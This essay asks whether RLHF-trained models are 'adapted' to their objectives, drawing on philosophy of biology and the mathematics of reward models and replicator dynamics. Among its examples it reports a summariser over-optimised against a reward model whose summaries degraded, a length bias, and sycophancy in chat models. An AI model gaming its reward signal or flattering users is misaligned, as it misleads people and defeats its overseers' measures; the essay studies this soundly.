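# Are trained AI systems adapted to their training objectives, and what does selection imply for safety?

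## What do "selected", "adapted" and "function" mean?

Artificial neural networks, the systems behind chatbots, image generators and game-playing programs, get their behaviour from training rather than from rules a programmer writes. Training automatically changes a network in small steps so that it scores better on some numerical measure. Because training strengthens whatever scores well and weakens whatever scores badly, people often describe it in the language of evolution. They say that training selects certain behaviours, that the model adapts to its objective, or that some part of the network has the function of recognising faces or closing brackets.

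A biologist who calls the heart an adaptation for pumping blood explains why animals have hearts and also sets a standard by which a heart can fail. A developer might argue in the same way that training favoured helpful answers, so an AI system is for helping, and an unhelpful answer is a malfunction. A critic could argue from the same facts that training favoured high scores, so the system is built for high scores, whatever its developers intended. Both arguments depend on what "selected", "adapted" and "function" mean, and biologists have used these words in more than one sense.

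### How training changes a network

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Before training, the parameters are random, so the probabilities are useless.

To improve them, training needs a loss: a single number that grows as the network does worse on a batch of examples. Calculus then gives the gradient, which records for each parameter how fast the loss would rise or fall if that parameter changed slightly. Gradient descent moves all the parameters a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

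θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the step size. The computer repeats this update over many batches, without anyone deciding what any one parameter should encode.

Large language models begin with pretraining on huge quantities of text, mostly from the web. The loss is prediction error, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives as −log P for each token, where P is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 for a token given probability 0.5 and 4.6 for one given 0.01. The resulting model is very good at continuing text, but that doesn't make it an assistant. Lambert gave the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to a large pretrained model, Llama 3.1 405B. It supplied George W. Bush's name and then continued with state governors,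 executive orders and a note on the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through further training of the kind described next, answered the question in two sentences and stopped.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for tasks where nobody can write down the right loss. Summarising is one such task, because people can recognise a good summary but no formula measures its quality well. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at the AI company OpenAI trained a summariser this way. They collected posts from the discussion site Reddit whose writers had added short summaries, and kept 123,169 posts after filtering. They then took pretrained models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters and continued next-token training on the summaries. This stage, called supervised fine-tuning, produces a model that imitates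 Reddit users summarising their own posts, including users who do it carelessly.

Then came the human judgments. Paid raters read a post with two candidate summaries and picked the better one, and the team gathered 64,832 such comparisons. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every summary that the model tries out, far more than people could supply, so the team trained another network to predict the raters' choices. This network is the reward model. For a post x and a summary y it produces a single number r(x, y), and its loss on each comparison is

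−log σ( r(x, preferred summary) − r(x, rejected summary) )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal scores for the two summaries give a loss of 0.69. If the preferred summary leads by 2 points the loss falls to 0.13, and if it trails by 2 points the loss is 2.13. Only the difference counts, so a score means nothing by itself. The team fixed the zero point by giving the human-written summaries an average of 0.

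The last stage is the reinforcement learning. In its vocabulary the summariser is a policy, a rule that turns each input into a probability distribution over outputs. The policy writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm with the name proximal policy optimisation adjusts the policy's parameters, so that summaries which score better than expected become more probable and those which score worse become less so. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the company's shorter account of the project, gives the total as one million such episodes. The reward model's score is not quite the whole of the reward, however:

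R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [ π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ]

The symbol π_RL(y|x) is the probability that the policy now gives to summary y, and π_SFT(y|x) is the probability that the supervised model gave it before reinforcement learning. The coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty. If a summary has become ten times as probable, the penalty lowers its reward by about 2.3β. The average of the logarithm over the summaries the policy writes is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing into a single way of writing and to keep its summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on.

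Raters preferred the summaries of the 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. OpenAI later used RLHF for ChatGPT. According to Lambert, RLHF is now one of several training stages, and developers combine it with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. Developers still use learned reward models where quality is a matter of human taste or judgment, as it is for summaries.

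### Selected in the past, useful now

Natural selection explains how organisms come to fit their surroundings without anyone designing them to. Godfrey-Smith (2007) observes in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* that short statements of the theory differ in detail but share variation, heredity and differences in fitness. For example, some wolves have longer legs than others (variation), and long-legged wolves tend to have long-legged pups (heredity). Long-legged wolves also catch some prey that other wolves miss, so they leave more offspring (differences in fitness), and the next generation has slightly longer legs on average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* treats this as one cycle, which has to repeat before it can explain adaptation or new species.

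Selection also requires that the difference in legs cause the difference in offspring. If a landslide happened to kill the short-legged wolves, long legs would become more common, but biologists would call that drift, meaning change by chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "different variants reproduce at different rates" could describe either selection or drift. Knowing that long-legged wolves left more offspring is therefore not enough to show that long legs were selected for.

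An adaptation, in the historical sense, is a trait that exists because selection favoured it for some effect. *Adaptation, Perfection, Function*, a chapter of Sterelny and Griffiths's philosophy of biology textbook (1999), uses the eye-blink reflex as an example. Ancestral animals that blinked did better because their eyes were safer, which is why their descendants blink. Calling the reflex an adaptation for protecting the eye is therefore a claim about the past, and watching someone blink today cannot settle it.

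A trait that is useful now is usually called "adaptive", which is different from being an adaptation. Reading is adaptive in most modern societies, where severe dyslexia is a disadvantage. But literacy has spread over a few thousand years, and Sterelny and Griffiths argue that the mental capacities behind it have not changed in that time. People read with abilities that their ancestors already had for other reasons, so reading is probably not an adaptation.

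A trait can also be an adaptation without being adaptive. According to Sterelny and Griffiths, the human appendix evolved because it housed bacteria that helped distant ancestors digest cellulose. Humans no longer need that help, so the appendix is no longer adaptive, but it is still an adaptation because it exists as a result of selection for that effect. Sterelny and Griffiths also give the example of the wings of the weka, a flightless New Zealand rail, which would still illustrate the point if the appendix turned out to have a present use.

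An exaptation is a feature that evolved for another use, or for no use at all, and that organisms later came to use in its current role. Gould and Vrba (1982) coined the word in *Exaptation* because biology had no noun for such features. Their best-known example is the feather. On a common hypothesis, feathers first spread because they kept animals warm, and only much later served for flight. Gould and Vrba did not vouch for this hypothesis, but they said that a small, running, feathered dinosaur ancestral to birds would be relevant evidence. According to Live Science's *Exaptation*, the earliest feathers did belong to dinosaurs that could not fly. Those feathers may have served for warmth or for visual display, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised 2026) quotes researchers who think the fossil evidence is not yet enough to tell which.

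Gould and Vrba also borrowed a case from Darwin. The skull bones of a newborn mammal have not yet fused, and the open seams between them let the head deform during birth. Darwin concluded that the seams came from the laws of growth and that mammals took advantage of them afterwards, because young birds and reptiles have the same seams and only have to climb out of a broken egg. George Williams and Walter Bock, biologists of the 1960s and 1970s, agreed on these facts but would have classified the seams in opposite ways. Williams reserved "adaptation" for what selection had built for its present role, so he would have called the help at birth a fortunate effect. Bock counted any feature that now helps its bearer to survive and reproduce, so he would have called the seams an important adaptation.

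Sterelny and Griffiths object that the term "exaptation" gives a special status to whichever selection pressure came first. Once feathers helped in flight, selection kept them and reshaped them for flying, and this later episode matters as much as the earlier one in explaining why feathers are so common today. On their view, a trait is an adaptation for every use that helps explain why it still exists. This seems right, and it matters for anything with a history in stages. A language model learns grammar in pretraining, and RLHF then preserves that ability and adapts it to writing summaries, so a label based only on pretraining would leave out the role of RLHF.

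It is therefore safest to use "adaptation" for the historical claim and "adaptive" for present usefulness. In another, comparative sense, an adaptation is the variant that performs best among a stated set in a given environment, whatever its history.

### Function, with and without a designer

Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only pumping is their function. A widely held explanation of the difference appeals to history. The philosopher Larry Wright proposed in the 1970s, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that the function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. Later philosophers interpreted the "because" in terms of natural selection. On their account, a trait's selected-effects function is the effect for which selection favoured it in the past. Hearts are there because they pumped blood, not because they thumped.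 Noses hold up spectacles, but they would be there without spectacles, so this is a lucky use rather than a function.

A function in this sense is a standard that a trait can fail to meet. A heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, which is why a doctor can call it defective and not merely different. A trait also keeps its function in circumstances where it is useless. Sterelny and Griffiths give the example of a polar bear on the grey concrete of a zoo, whose white coat is still for camouflage even though it does not hide the bear.

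None of this requires that anyone wanted hearts to pump, whereas an artefact can get its purpose from someone's intention. Windscreen wipers, an example in *Function and Teleology*, are on the car because they clear water, just as hearts are in the body because they pump blood, but a manufacturer foresaw that effect and put the wipers there. An intention can give a thing a purpose before it has done anything. A new wiper that has never been used is for clearing rain, and so is a badly designed one that only smears it. Selection has no foresight, so it can favour only effects that a trait has actually had.

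The Reddit summariser has both sorts of history. Its designers knew what they wanted and wrote it down. A long automatic process also strengthened some of its tendencies and weakened others according to a score. The process may have favoured exactly what the designers intended, but that would need to be shown.

### One summariser, four possible targets

There are at least four things to which a summariser with this history might be adapted.

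- Accurate summaries. Stiennon and colleagues defined the task as summaries "as good as possible, according to our judgments", and they judged a summary by how faithfully it conveys the post to someone who cannot see the post. This is the intended function.
- The raters' approval, meaning the choice that a paid rater makes between two summaries on a screen.
- The reward model's score, the number r(x, y), which apart from the KL penalty is the only thing that reached the policy during reinforcement learning.
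- Surface features that tend to go with high scores, such as length or a confident tone.

For much of the project these went together, which is why the method worked at all. The raters agreed with the researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on only 73%, so the raters stood in for them about as well as anyone could. The second figure also suggests that "accurate", or at least "good", was not precisely defined even for the people who chose it as the target. The reward model had learned a good deal about content. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, so that it attributed an action to the wrong person, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time.

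The intended function, the raters' approval and the reward model's score can differ, though, and there is some evidence of a gap between each pair. In an earlier OpenAI project, raters often gave high marks to summaries that the researchers thought mediocre, so summaries could win approval without serving the intended function well. OpenAI reports that the quality of the resulting models suffered. To compare the reward model with the raters, Stiennon and colleagues had people improve summaries with small edits. When the edits made a summary shorter, human evaluators preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. The raters somewhat favored longer summaries, and the reward model's scores favored them more strongly.

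Training harder to raise the score widened the gap between the score and the raters' judgments. With light training against an early reward model, the raters thought the summaries improved. With much heavier training, the predicted quality kept rising while the raters' verdicts fell, until higher scores went with worse summaries. For a Reddit post asking whether 28 was too late to take up gymnastics, an over-trained policy produced a summary that probably no one would judge to be good. It began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ended in a string of obscenities.

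A preference for longer summaries is partly legitimate, because a longer summary can cover more of the post, and the RLHF models improved most on coverage. Still, when the researchers corrected for length, the larger model's win rate against the human-written summaries dropped from about 70% to 65%, and differences in length accounted for roughly a third of its advantage over the supervised model of the same size. The evidence on tone comes from chat models, not this summariser. Lambert warns that preference data can give too much weight to sounding supportive or confident and too little to being accurate or suitably unsure, and he links this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It is reasonable to expect the same bias in a summariser whose raters read quickly, but that is an extrapolation.

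OpenAI's raters preferred long summaries, and the company wrote that its models "adapted to that preference" until their summaries were as long as the task permitted. This could mean that the summariser writes at length because long summaries earned reward during training, which is a claim about history. It could also mean that long summaries please raters now, or that a long-winded summariser beats its terser rivals. If the history is what counts, the raters' preference affected the policy only through the reward model's score, so one could ask why the preference should get the credit rather than the score or the length itself. The summariser might be adapted to accuracy, approval, score or length, or to none of them.

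## Is training a neural network a kind of selection?

Asking which of the four targets the summariser is adapted to, in the historical sense, assumes that training can select things. One reason to doubt this is that training differs from natural selection. Long legs spread among wolves because many wolves are alive at once, they differ, and some leave more pups than others. Gradient descent adjusts a single network, so no rival networks die out and no network has offspring. Mutations also occur regardless of whether they help, whereas gradient descent computes which direction lowers the loss before it changes the network.

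In *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation*, Erden and Faltings (2025) see a close analogy between machine learning and twentieth-century evolutionary theory, but they describe learning as parameters sliding down a fixed error landscape and evolution as a statistical property of populations. Reducing an error step by step is not enough to count as selection, since tuning a guitar string does the same and we would not say that its final pitch had been selected.

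The objection fits supervised gradient descent, the method used in pretraining. But developers also reward outputs a model has produced, keep the best of several answers, and choose among finished networks. Mathematical results also connect even plain gradient descent with evolution, though it isn't immediately obvious how much they prove.

### The Price equation

Biologists have a very general formula for change in a population, the Price equation, and Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, uses it to compare natural selection with learning algorithms. Let z be a trait, such as leg length, and let w be relative fitness, an individual's number of descendants divided by the population average. The average trait then changes by

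Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

The covariance is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more descendants. The other term is the average difference between descendants and their ancestors, weighted by fitness. Suppose half the wolves have legs 70 cm long and a relative fitness of 0.8, and half have legs 80 cm long and a relative fitness of 1.2. The covariance is 1 cm, so if pups match their parents, the average rises from 75 cm to 76 cm. If all pups instead grow legs 0.5 cm shorter than their parents', the average rises only to 75.5 cm.

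Frank gets the equation by subtracting the old average from the new one and rearranging. He assumes nothing about why the frequencies changed, and w measures only how much they did. A landslide that happened to kill the short-legged wolves would therefore also produce a positive covariance. Frank calls the equation a notational description of change, so a process can fit it without being selection.

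If the "population" is one network, w is 1 and the covariance is zero. The whole effect of training then falls under E(w Δz), alongside pups that differ from their parents. Frank connects the two cases in another way. In a population with several traits, he writes the covariance term as

Δθ = M f

where θ now stands for the average traits, f contains the slope of fitness on each trait, and M is a matrix recording how much the traits vary and vary together. He then lets the population bunch up around its average. As the differences shrink, the slopes in f become the gradient at a single point. Gradient descent has the same form, with f as the downhill direction of the loss and M as the step size η, equal in every direction. Frank's case for treating the two alike is that, apart from terms for bias and noise, M and f are all one needs to calculate the update. Knowing the frequencies behind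 them adds nothing.

The algebra is correct, but M means different things in evolution and gradient descent. In evolution, M depends on the population's variation, so a population cannot evolve in a direction in which it does not vary, however steep the slope. If there is no variation at all, M is zero and evolution stops. Gradient descent can continue without variation because the programmer chooses M, as Frank makes clear. His result therefore shows that selection and gradient descent share a mathematical form, but it doesn't answer the objection that training lacks rival variants.

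### Blind mutation can follow the gradient

The objection about blindness is weaker than it looks. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) studied a very simple evolutionary method that adds a small random number to every parameter of a single network. If the loss does not rise, the method keeps the change. If the loss rises by ΔL, it keeps the change with probability exp(−k ΔL), where a larger k makes the test stricter, and otherwise restores the original network.

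They proved that, for very small mutations with standard deviation s, the network moves on average as it would under gradient descent with step size ks²/2. Random changes point in all directions, but the test keeps downhill ones more often, so the sideways movements cancel on average, leaving a drift downhill. If the test rejects every change that raises the loss, the average step still points down the gradient, but its length no longer depends on how steep the slope is.

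Whitelam and colleagues also checked this numerically by training a network with 7,489 parameters to reproduce a sine curve, once by gradient descent and many times by mutation. The individual mutation runs scattered around the gradient-descent result, and averaging them gave almost the same network. The proof applies when the loss is a fixed function of the parameters and mutations are small. Networks can still learn through larger mutations, but they follow a different path. The proof also doesn't cover methods in which whole populations of networks exchange information or the wiring mutates.

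In the mutation method, two networks exist at each step, the original and an altered copy, and only one continues. Gradient descent reaches the same result without making a copy. If selection is a fact about history, then one of two networks with identical parameters could be a product of selection while the other is not, just as the landslide wolves have the same legs as the selected ones but a different history. Identical networks will behave identically on new inputs, as Whitelam and colleagues point out. So the equivalence supports applying predictions about behaviour from one method to the other, but not claims about what a feature was selected for.

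Evolution strategies come closer to biological selection because they use a real population. Frank describes a popular version, CMA-ES, which is useful when nobody can calculate a gradient. The algorithm draws a batch of parameter settings at random around a current centre, tests each one, and moves the centre towards the best performers. It also adjusts the spread of the next batch so that variation does not run out, as it can in a natural population after strong selection. The candidates all exist and differ from one another, and their scores decide how much each contributes to the next batch. However, no candidate has offspring of its own, because each new batch inherits from a blend of the best performers.

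### Outputs as a population

Reinforcement learning also trains one network, but the network generates many outputs. In pretraining, the text already contains the correct next token, and the update makes that token more probable whether or not the model would have chosen it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own outputs, and the update makes each one more or less probable depending on its score. This is trial and error, and the probability of each output behaves much like the frequency of a type of organism in a population.

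The likeness is exact in a simple case. Take one prompt and a fixed list of possible outputs, where output i earns reward r_i. Give each output its own adjustable number θ_i, and turn these into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_i = exp(θ_i) / Σ_j exp(θ_j)

Write r̄ for the average reward, Σ_j p_j r_j. Evolutionary theorists describe competition among types with the replicator equation,

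dp_i/dt = p_i (r_i − r̄)

in which a type spreads if it does better than the current average and declines if it does worse.

The ordinary gradient of r̄ with respect to θ_i is p_i (r_i − r̄), so θ_i hardly changes when output i is rare. The natural policy gradient, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces to Kakade in 2001, corrects for this by measuring the size of a step by the change in the probabilities rather than in the parameters. It multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix F. For a softmax, F has p_i(1 − p_i) on its diagonal and −p_i p_j elsewhere, and multiplying F by the list of rewards gives p_i (r_i − r̄), the ordinary gradient. Multiplying the ordinary gradient by the inverse of F therefore makes each θ_i change at the rate r_i, apart from a constant shared by all the outputs, which doesn't affect the softmax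 probabilities. The p_i then follow the replicator equation.

Suppose three outputs have probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and rewards (1, 0, 2). The average reward is 0.9, so the probabilities start to change at rates of 0.05, −0.27 and 0.22. The average reward rises at a rate of 0.49, which is the variance of the rewards. This is the covariance term of the Price equation with reward as both the trait and the fitness.

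Algorithms take finite steps, and the equivalent update multiplies each probability by exp(step size × value), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives this form for the natural policy gradient, and *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) gives it, with a step size of 1, for the standard replicator process in discrete time. *Natural Gradient in Evolutionary Games* (Jaćimović, 2022) has a related result for continuous traits with a Gaussian distribution, which links the replicator equation to evolution strategies.

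All this depends on using the natural gradient. Suppose the probabilities are (0.60, 0.39, 0.01), with the same rewards as before. Under the replicator equation, the rare third output, which earns the most, grows fastest in proportion to its size. Under the ordinary gradient, its probability falls at first because the number behind the common first output rises so much faster. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, proved that the ordinary gradient still eventually eliminates every output that earns less than the maximum reward. They also found that when two outputs tie for the best reward, the one that started out more common keeps growing relative to the other, whereas the replicator equation would keep their ratio constant. So under the ordinary gradient, some outputs gain partly because they were already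 common.

Large models depart from the simple case in other ways too. Proximal policy optimisation, the algorithm used to train the Reddit summariser, does not apply the exact natural-gradient update, though according to the economics survey it belongs to a family that scaled that approach up to deep networks. A network also has no separate parameter for each summary. A change that makes one summary more probable also affects others that resemble it, so the replicator equation is an idealisation.

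Barzdukas and colleagues showed that something like the idealised process can nevertheless happen inside a real language model. They used supervised fine-tuning to give a model with about a billion parameters two ways of answering multiple-choice questions. As "Alice" it answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, and as "Bob" it did the reverse. At first it used each name about half the time. The team then ran reinforcement learning on A-labelled questions alone, rewarding correct answers. The model came to answer almost always as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A-labelled questions and fell from 40% to zero on B-labelled ones, although the questions were the same apart from the label.

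The reward favoured one existing way of answering over another. This is about as close to selection between variants as a single network could get. The name and the refusals on B were part of the favoured way of answering, so they became more common too. Training selected for correct answers on A, because these caused the reward, but there was only selection of saying "I am Alice", which accompanied those answers without causing the reward. Barzdukas and colleagues built the two policies on purpose, and they don't claim that ordinary models contain such clearly separate policies.

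### Where the KL penalty leads

RLHF usually adds the KL penalty described earlier. If p_i⁰ stands for the starting probabilities, training tries to maximise

Σ_i p_i r_i − β Σ_i p_i log(p_i / p_i⁰)

At the best distribution, r_i − β log(p_i / p_i⁰) must be the same for every output. If it were higher for one output than for another, shifting a little probability towards the higher one would improve the total. Solving for p_i gives

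p_i = p_i⁰ exp(r_i / β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. The optimum is therefore the starting distribution reweighted by the exponential of the reward.

With starting probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), rewards (1, 0, 2) and β = 1, the weights before rescaling are 1.36, 0.30 and 1.48. Dividing by their total gives about (0.43, 0.10, 0.47). The first output ends up less common than it began, even though its reward of 1 was above the initial average of 0.9. As the third output becomes more common, the average reward passes 1 and the first output's probability starts to fall. Halving the penalty to β = 0.5 gives about (0.25, 0.02, 0.73).

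Running the replicator equation for a time 1/β produces exactly this distribution, as would one generation of selection with fitness proportional to exp(r_i/β). Under the formula, an output with a starting probability of zero stays at zero, a limit that RLHF would share with selection on existing variation. In practice, a softmax gives every possible text some tiny probability, so the limit is a matter of degree.

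RLHF isn't necessarily selection just because its optimum looks like the result of selection. The formula gives only the final distribution, and it describes the trained model only if the policy can represent that optimum and training reaches it. A developer could produce the same distribution by selection in the plainest sense, drawing outputs from the starting model and keeping each one with probability exp((r_i − 2)/β), where 2 is the highest available reward. Another method might calculate the final probabilities directly, without trying any outputs.

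### Keeping the best

Best-of-n sampling involves no training. The model writes n answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. With the same three outputs and n = 2, the system returns the worst output only if the model draws it twice, which has a probability of 0.09. It returns the best output if at least one draw produces it, which has a probability of 0.36, and the middle output with the remaining probability of 0.55. With n = 4, the best output's probability rises to 0.59. Only the ranking of the rewards matters, so raising the top reward from 2 to 200 would not change these probabilities. Under exponential reweighting, the same change would give the best output almost all the probability.

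When a model generates n answers and a score determines which one is kept, the answers do compete with each other. But the network doesn't change, so the next request starts from the same distribution and improvements can't accumulate. They can accumulate over repeated rounds if developers train the model on the winning answers, because that training affects what it writes later.

Developers also save copies of a network during training, called checkpoints, and sometimes run the whole training process several times with different random starts or settings. They test the resulting networks, release one and perhaps use it as the starting point for the next model. This is selection in the literal sense, since the networks differ and developers copy one because of how it performed. However, the pool is often small, and gradient-based training is responsible for most of the networks' performance.

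### What competes with what?

Supervised gradient descent and reinforcement learning are the harder cases, because nothing in them obviously reproduces. Many philosophers who explain functions by past selection think reproduction is essential. Garson (2016) disagrees in *A generalized selected effects theory of function*. On his theory, a trait's function is the activity that contributed to its bearer's differential reproduction or differential retention within a population. A trait can therefore have a function because it helped its bearer last longer than others in the population, even if nothing reproduced.

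In *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain* (2012), Garson points out that parts of the brain help people to read or to play Tetris, and evolution cannot have selected them for that. Connections between neurons do not reproduce, but some outlast others because of what they do. In one of his examples, an octopus has a neuron that responds to crabs and connects to two others, one that causes attack and one that causes retreat. A crab nips the octopus, the pain suppresses the attack connection, and the retreat connection remains. Garson holds that the surviving connection now has the function of causing retreat. Its history explains why it is there and gives a standard by which it could malfunction. Selection by reproduction was attractive as an account of function for the same two reasons.

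Lasting longer cannot be sufficient, though. Soft rocks on a beach wear away sooner than hard ones, but resisting erosion is not the function of hardness. Garson first answered that the rocks do not affect one another's chances, so they are not a population. His critics then imagined rocks grinding together in a tumbler, which do affect one another's chances. In his revised theory, members of a population must be of the same type and affect one another's prospects by using a common resource. Two mice running for one food pellet meet this condition because the mouse that eats it leaves nothing for the other. The tumbling rocks do not meet it, since a rock that grinds down its neighbour uses up nothing the neighbour needed.

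Individual weights in a neural network do not seem to meet this condition. Ordinary gradient descent changes their values but removes none of them, so no weight outlasts another. Garson distinguishes neural selection from neural construction, in which activity forms connections without selecting among them. Gradient descent on weights looks more like construction.

Circuits, meaning groups of weights that carry out a computation, are a better candidate. Suppose two circuits contribute amounts a and b to a prediction that should equal 1, and the loss is (1 − a − b)². The push on b is then 2(1 − a − b), which is 2 when both contributions are zero but only 0.2 if a has already reached 0.9 and b is still zero. Whichever circuit learns first uses up most of the error that would have trained the other. The remaining error is arguably a common resource, and some training methods also shrink weights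 that the loss does not sustain, so a circuit that loses out could fade away. But a researcher would have to show that two such circuits existed and that one lost because of the other. The researcher would also have to decide where each circuit begins and ends on grounds other than convenience, since Garson wants functions to be independent of anyone's interests.

Outputs have clearer boundaries. The probabilities of all the answers to a prompt sum to 1, so one answer can gain only if others lose. That alone doesn't make them competitors, since the proportions of hard and soft rocks on a beach also sum to 1. But a policy gives only one answer at a time, so its possible answers compete to be given, and strengthening one makes the others less likely. An answer is over once the policy has written it, so training retains a disposition to answer in that way. Garson accepts such cases. He says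 that an infant who learns that a piercing cry brings its father has acquired a disposition with a new function, because reward reinforced it over the alternatives.

Roloff (2023), in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?*, defends the reproduction requirement against Garson. One of his arguments concerns the boundaries of a population. The octopus's neurons depend on the octopus staying alive, and the octopus competes with others for food, so its neurons also compete with neurons in other animals. Treating all these neurons as one population no longer explains why one connection outlasted the other. Garson's later revision excludes rocks, and it excludes predators and their prey by requiring members to be of one type. But it isn't clear that the revision solves the boundary problem, because neurons in two hungry octopuses are of the same type and need the same food.

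Roloff's other arguments would apply even to a well-defined population. Retention can remove less successful individuals, but it cannot spread a trait from one individual to many. It also preserves individuals whole, so a synapse that survives keeps nearly all its properties, whereas reproduction with variation can separate a useful trait from the traits that happened to accompany it. He concludes that functions gained by mere persistence are borderline cases at best.

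These points count less against treating the reinforcement of outputs as selection than they do against the octopus example. An answer can go from rare to common, as the third output did when it rose from 0.2 to 0.47. This resembles growth more than thinning, and Roloff leaves open how to classify crystals that grow at different rates. Ruth Millikan, whose theory Roloff defends, also treats some learned behaviour as a product of selection. Garson explains that she counts the repetition of a rewarded behaviour as a kind of copying. So someone who thinks selection requires reproduction can still accept reinforcement learning as selection, if each repetition of an answer counts as a copy.

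The same move does not make supervised gradient descent a kind of selection on Millikan's account. As Roloff presents that account, B copies A if B has certain features because A had them, and would have differed if A had. A network after an update depends on the network before it in roughly this way. But the Earth's position this year also depends in this way on its position a year ago, which is why Millikan requires selection as well as copying. Supervised gradient descent has only one network at each step, so there are no rivals for it to be selected over.

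In the judgments below, "selection" means, as defined at the start, that some variants persist or multiply more than others because of what they do.

| Procedure | Variants that compete | What carries over | Is it selection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised gradient descent | None as a rule; possibly circuits | The adjusted network | Not in general, though its path can match that of a mutation process |
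| Mutating and testing one network | The original and an altered copy | The survivor | Yes, between two networks at a time |
| Evolution strategies | A batch of parameter settings | A blend of the best | Yes, with blended inheritance |
| Policy-gradient reinforcement learning | Dispositions to give different outputs | Changed probabilities | Yes, if retention or repetition is enough |
| Best-of-n sampling | Finished answers | Nothing, unless training follows | One round only |
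| Choosing checkpoints or runs | Whole networks | Copies of the winner | Yes, by any of these accounts |

A claim about what training selected in the Reddit summariser therefore has to name a stage of training. The model's grammar came mostly from pretraining, where it is safer to say that gradient descent shaped the model than that it selected anything. Its long summaries could be a product of selection during reinforcement learning, because the policy produced both longer and shorter summaries and their scores affected which became more common. One would still have to show that length itself raised the scores, rather than just accompanying better coverage of the post.

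## Adapted compared with which alternatives, and by what measure?

One could also call the summariser adapted without claiming anything about what training selected. In *Adaptations* (2001), Reeve and Sherman define an adaptation, as they first did in 1993, as the variant with the "highest reproductive success among a well-specified set of variants" in a given environment. Suppose that on an open plain, wolves with 70 cm legs raise an average of 2.0 pups, those with 80 cm legs raise 2.6, and those with 90 cm legs raise 2.3. Legs of 80 cm are the adaptation, whether they spread because they helped in hunting or because a landslide killed most of the other wolves. If the comparison leaves out 80 cm, legs of 90 cm are the adaptation instead. The ranking might also be different in deep snow.

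A trait can meet either the historical definition or this comparative one without meeting the other. The human appendix is an adaptation in the historical sense, but it is one in the comparative sense only if people with an appendix now leave more descendants than people without one. A mutation that first appeared yesterday has no history of selection, but it is an adaptation in the comparative sense if it does better than every alternative in the set.

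### Why past selection is hard to recover

The comparative definition is attractive partly because it doesn't require anyone to reconstruct past selection. In *Adaptations and History*, Lauder, Leroi and Rose (1993) explain why such reconstruction is so difficult by criticizing a method that many biologists had recently adopted. Researchers using the method start from a family tree of species and find a point where the environment changed. They choose a kind of performance that might have mattered in the new environment, look for a bodily change that might have affected it, and test whether the new trait performs better than the ancestral one. For example, if some ground-dwelling animals moved into the trees and their limbs later changed, researchers might compare how fast animals with the old and new limbs run along a branch.

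A faster run would not show that selection favoured the new limbs for running. Selection may have favoured larger bodies, and the limbs may have changed only because the same genes affect both. It may also have favoured climbing, feeding or carrying young, all of which are part of living in trees. Performance also differs from fitness. Lauder and colleagues imagine a gene variant that makes animals slower sprinters but improves their survival and fertility. The variant spreads by natural selection, yet a biologist who measured only sprinting would conclude that the animals had become worse adapted.

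Lauder and colleagues do accept comparative evidence as strong when the same trait has evolved independently many times in the same sort of environment. AI developers can produce such repetitions by running training again. They can also keep the "ancestor", such as the summariser before reinforcement learning, which biologists usually can't do. But repetition doesn't separate traits that tend to go together, such as a summary's length and its coverage of the post. A comparative claim can be made without knowing which of these traits the reward favoured, but it doesn't explain why the summariser writes as it does.

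### A form for comparative claims

Reproductive success has no obvious counterpart for a summariser, so anyone who calls it adapted has to supply a measure as well as a set of alternatives. The full claim has this form:

A system is adapted to an objective, relative to a given reference class, metric and environment, if no member of that class does better than the system on that metric in that environment.

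The objective is what the claim is about, such as accurate summaries. The metric is a number used as a proxy for it, such as the share of readers who can answer a question about a post after reading only the summary. If the metric is a poor guide to the objective, the comparison supports only a claim about the metric. The environment is the range of inputs and circumstances in which the systems are compared. The system that best summarises Reddit posts may not be the best at summarising legal contracts.

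A system that is not the best may still score close to the best. Its regret is the gap between its score and the best score in the class. For prediction tasks, this gap can be a relative entropy.

### Which alternatives?

Networks with random parameters are the easiest alternatives to beat. A network that spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens has a loss of ln 50,000, or about 10.8 per token, and writes gibberish. Compared with such networks, the summariser is adapted to accuracy, to the raters' approval and to the reward model's score. The comparison confirms that training had an effect, but it doesn't distinguish between those three targets.

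A much narrower class contains the networks produced by repeating the same training procedure and changing only the seed. A seed is the number from which the computer generates the random choices in training, such as the starting parameters and the order of the examples. The best of five such networks may have come first mostly by luck, and the worst could still be an excellent summariser.

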